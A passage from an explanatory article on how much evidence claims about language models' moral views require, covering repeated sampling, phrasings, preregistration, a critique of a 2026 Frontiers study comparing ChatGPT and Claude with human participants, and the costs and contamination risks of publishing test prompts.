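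Huang also released the prompts, the raw answers with their dates, and software that recalculates the published estimates from those answers. This lets a sceptic apply a different coding rule without paying for new answers.

Proving that an analysis was fixed in advance is harder. Before decoding Haiku's yes-or-no answers to ten new dilemmas, Huang saved the predictions in a file with a digital fingerprint, which would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The fingerprint can't show when Huang made the file, because no outside service recorded the time. Depositing the plan in a public registry would have settled this with little effort.

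### Wording the claim

The invented case of Rosa, whose friend Tom paid his rent late, shows how much evidence different claims need. In this case, a model answered five versions of the question 20 times each.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| "It once answered that Rosa should mention the late payments." | One complete transcript, with the model version and date |
| "To this prompt it usually answers that she should." | Repeats in separate conversations, such as 17 of 20 |
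| "Across these phrasings it favours mentioning them." | The total, 74 of 100, together with the result for each phrasing |
| "It holds the view that she should mention them." | More than this test can provide |

For the second claim, where 17 of 20 answers agree, the estimated range for the true rate is 62 to 97 percent, which supports "usually" but not "almost always". With 20 repeats, at least 15 answers have to agree before the range excludes an even split. The claim should also include the prompt, since another wording may get a different answer.

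The third claim would mislead without the separate results for each version. A fair summary would say that the model favoured mentioning the payments in four of the five versions and usually contradicted itself in the fifth, which reversed the question. Saying "however you ask" instead of "these phrasings" would require testing a larger and more varied set. None of these claims extends to honesty in general, because all five versions are about one landlord and one tenant.

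To say that the model holds a view, a tester would need to show that its preference stays the same when the answer format changes and also appears in its free text and ratings. The verdict should change with the facts that matter and with no others, and the model should treat similar cases alike. A model may recommend one thing and do another, so if someone asks it to draft Rosa's reply, the draft should mention the late payments. These results should still hold some weeks later.

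Even then, the word "view" suggests that the model believes something, and answers alone can't show whether it does. Some philosophers deny that a model's words mean anything. Huang's ratings, free answers and balanced yes-or-no questions produced similar rankings of the dilemmas, but Huang doesn't treat that agreement as proof of moral competence. In most studies, the evidence supports saying only that a model "consistently favours" an answer.

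Claims that a model lacks a moral quality need evidence too. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* describes a study in which four chatbots chose between important values, such as worker safety and protecting the environment. The chatbots rated these choices as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial. David Kidd, one of the researchers, concludes that the chatbots sound ethically sensitive but are not. The uniform choices are a reason to distrust the difficulty ratings, but they don't prove insensitivity, because a judge can agonise over a case and still decide it the same way every time. The article identifies the models only as GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude, and Kidd calls them outdated, so the conclusion shouldn't extend to current chatbots.

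### Applying the list to a published comparison

A study published in the *Frontiers* journal series in January 2026 shows why such a list is needed. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same 12 scenarios that about 1,700 Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. They used the public websites with default settings and kept the original wording, options and rating scales. They conclude that the models are sensitive to context and don't simply favour utilitarian choices.

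Keeping the original wording was sensible because it gave people and models the same questions. Using the websites was also sensible because they are what most users see. But the article doesn't report which language the scenarios were in when the models were tested, even though the difference between Persian and English is a main theme of the human studies. It also doesn't report whether each scenario started a new conversation.

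The larger problem is that the article lists each model's result on four yes-or-no questions as "1 (100%)", beside percentages from hundreds of people, and describes no repeats. A single "no" could come from a model that always answers no or, at the usual 95 percent level, from one that does so only 5 percent of the time. Setting that "100%" next to the 63 percent of Persian-language participants who wouldn't push the man off the footbridge makes the model look more consistent than anyone knows it to be.

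The four questions ask whether to push the man in the footbridge dilemma, keep money from a lost wallet, lie on a résumé or meet a judge socially to win a case. Both models answered no to all four, and Barabadi and colleagues read this as deontological reasoning. However, a model biased toward the word "no" would give the same answers. Most current models would probably reject lying on a résumé in any format, but the footbridge answer is less certain, and nobody reversed the questions to check for this bias.

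The hospital scenarios are better evidence of sensitivity to context. Both models answered yes to taking a hospital director's son off a ventilator when it would save five COVID-19 patients, and no when it wouldn't. That difference should affect the answer, and the yes answers show that the models don't always answer no. With one answer per version, chance could still explain some of the pattern.

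Barabadi and colleagues recognise that the order of the options can affect a model's answers, and they write that they reordered the options as a check. But the table they cite for the results compares model versions, so it doesn't show whether order mattered. ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same choice 82.4 percent of the time, and Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 did so 70.6 percent of the time, which would fit 14 and 12 matches out of 17. The ChatGPT figure doesn't show that the versions differ, because a single model that gives its usual answer to a two-option question 90 percent of the time would give the same answer twice only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

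When a model refused, the researchers asked it again to choose from the options. They don't report how often this happened, so readers can't tell which answers the models gave without being asked again.

The article acknowledges that the researchers didn't systematically control the version or temperature and couldn't vary the prompts, yet it suggests that organisations can, with human oversight, "cautiously rely on LLMs as decision-support tools". One answer per question is too little evidence for that advice, though it can support a sentence such as "In one answer each, on their public websites, ChatGPT and Claude both declined to push the man."

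### What full reporting costs

Most items on the list take time rather than money. Recording a version number, saving the transcripts and publishing the prompts are nearly free. Collecting more answers need not cost much either. Testing two models on twelve scenarios, each in five phrasings asked four times, takes 480 conversations. Someone pasting in one a minute by hand would finish in eight hours, and a short program would be much faster.

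Free-text answers take more work to score because somebody has to read them. An AI judge can do most of the reading, but people still have to check a sample. Writing different phrasings and checking that they mean the same thing also takes skilled labour, and sending the same prompt more often does little to reduce that work.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. For moral claims, a reasonable answer is that smaller tests should support only weaker claims. If journals demanded the 1,700 calls per phrasing that some equivalence tests need, they would shut out many small teams and leave the subject to wealthy laboratories and to developers, who have an interest in the results. Journals could instead require full disclosure from everyone and accept small studies if their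 claims are modest.

Developers could save research teams work by announcing when they change the software around a model. At present, each team has to look for these changes itself by repeating old prompts.

If researchers publish every prompt, the prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on twenty paraphrases of a dilemma, along with a discussion of what a consistent answer would be, may answer those twenty consistently and still contradict itself on a new one. The international guide suggests keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private. Moral dilemmas usually have no answer key, so researchers would have to hide the questions, and readers then couldn't check whether the different phrasings mean the same thing.

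In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers haven't seen, beginning with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Researchers testing moral consistency could do something similar by publishing the phrasings behind their main results and holding back a second set for future models. An independent reviewer would first check that its phrasings mean the same as the published ones. The researchers could release the second set once they stop using it.
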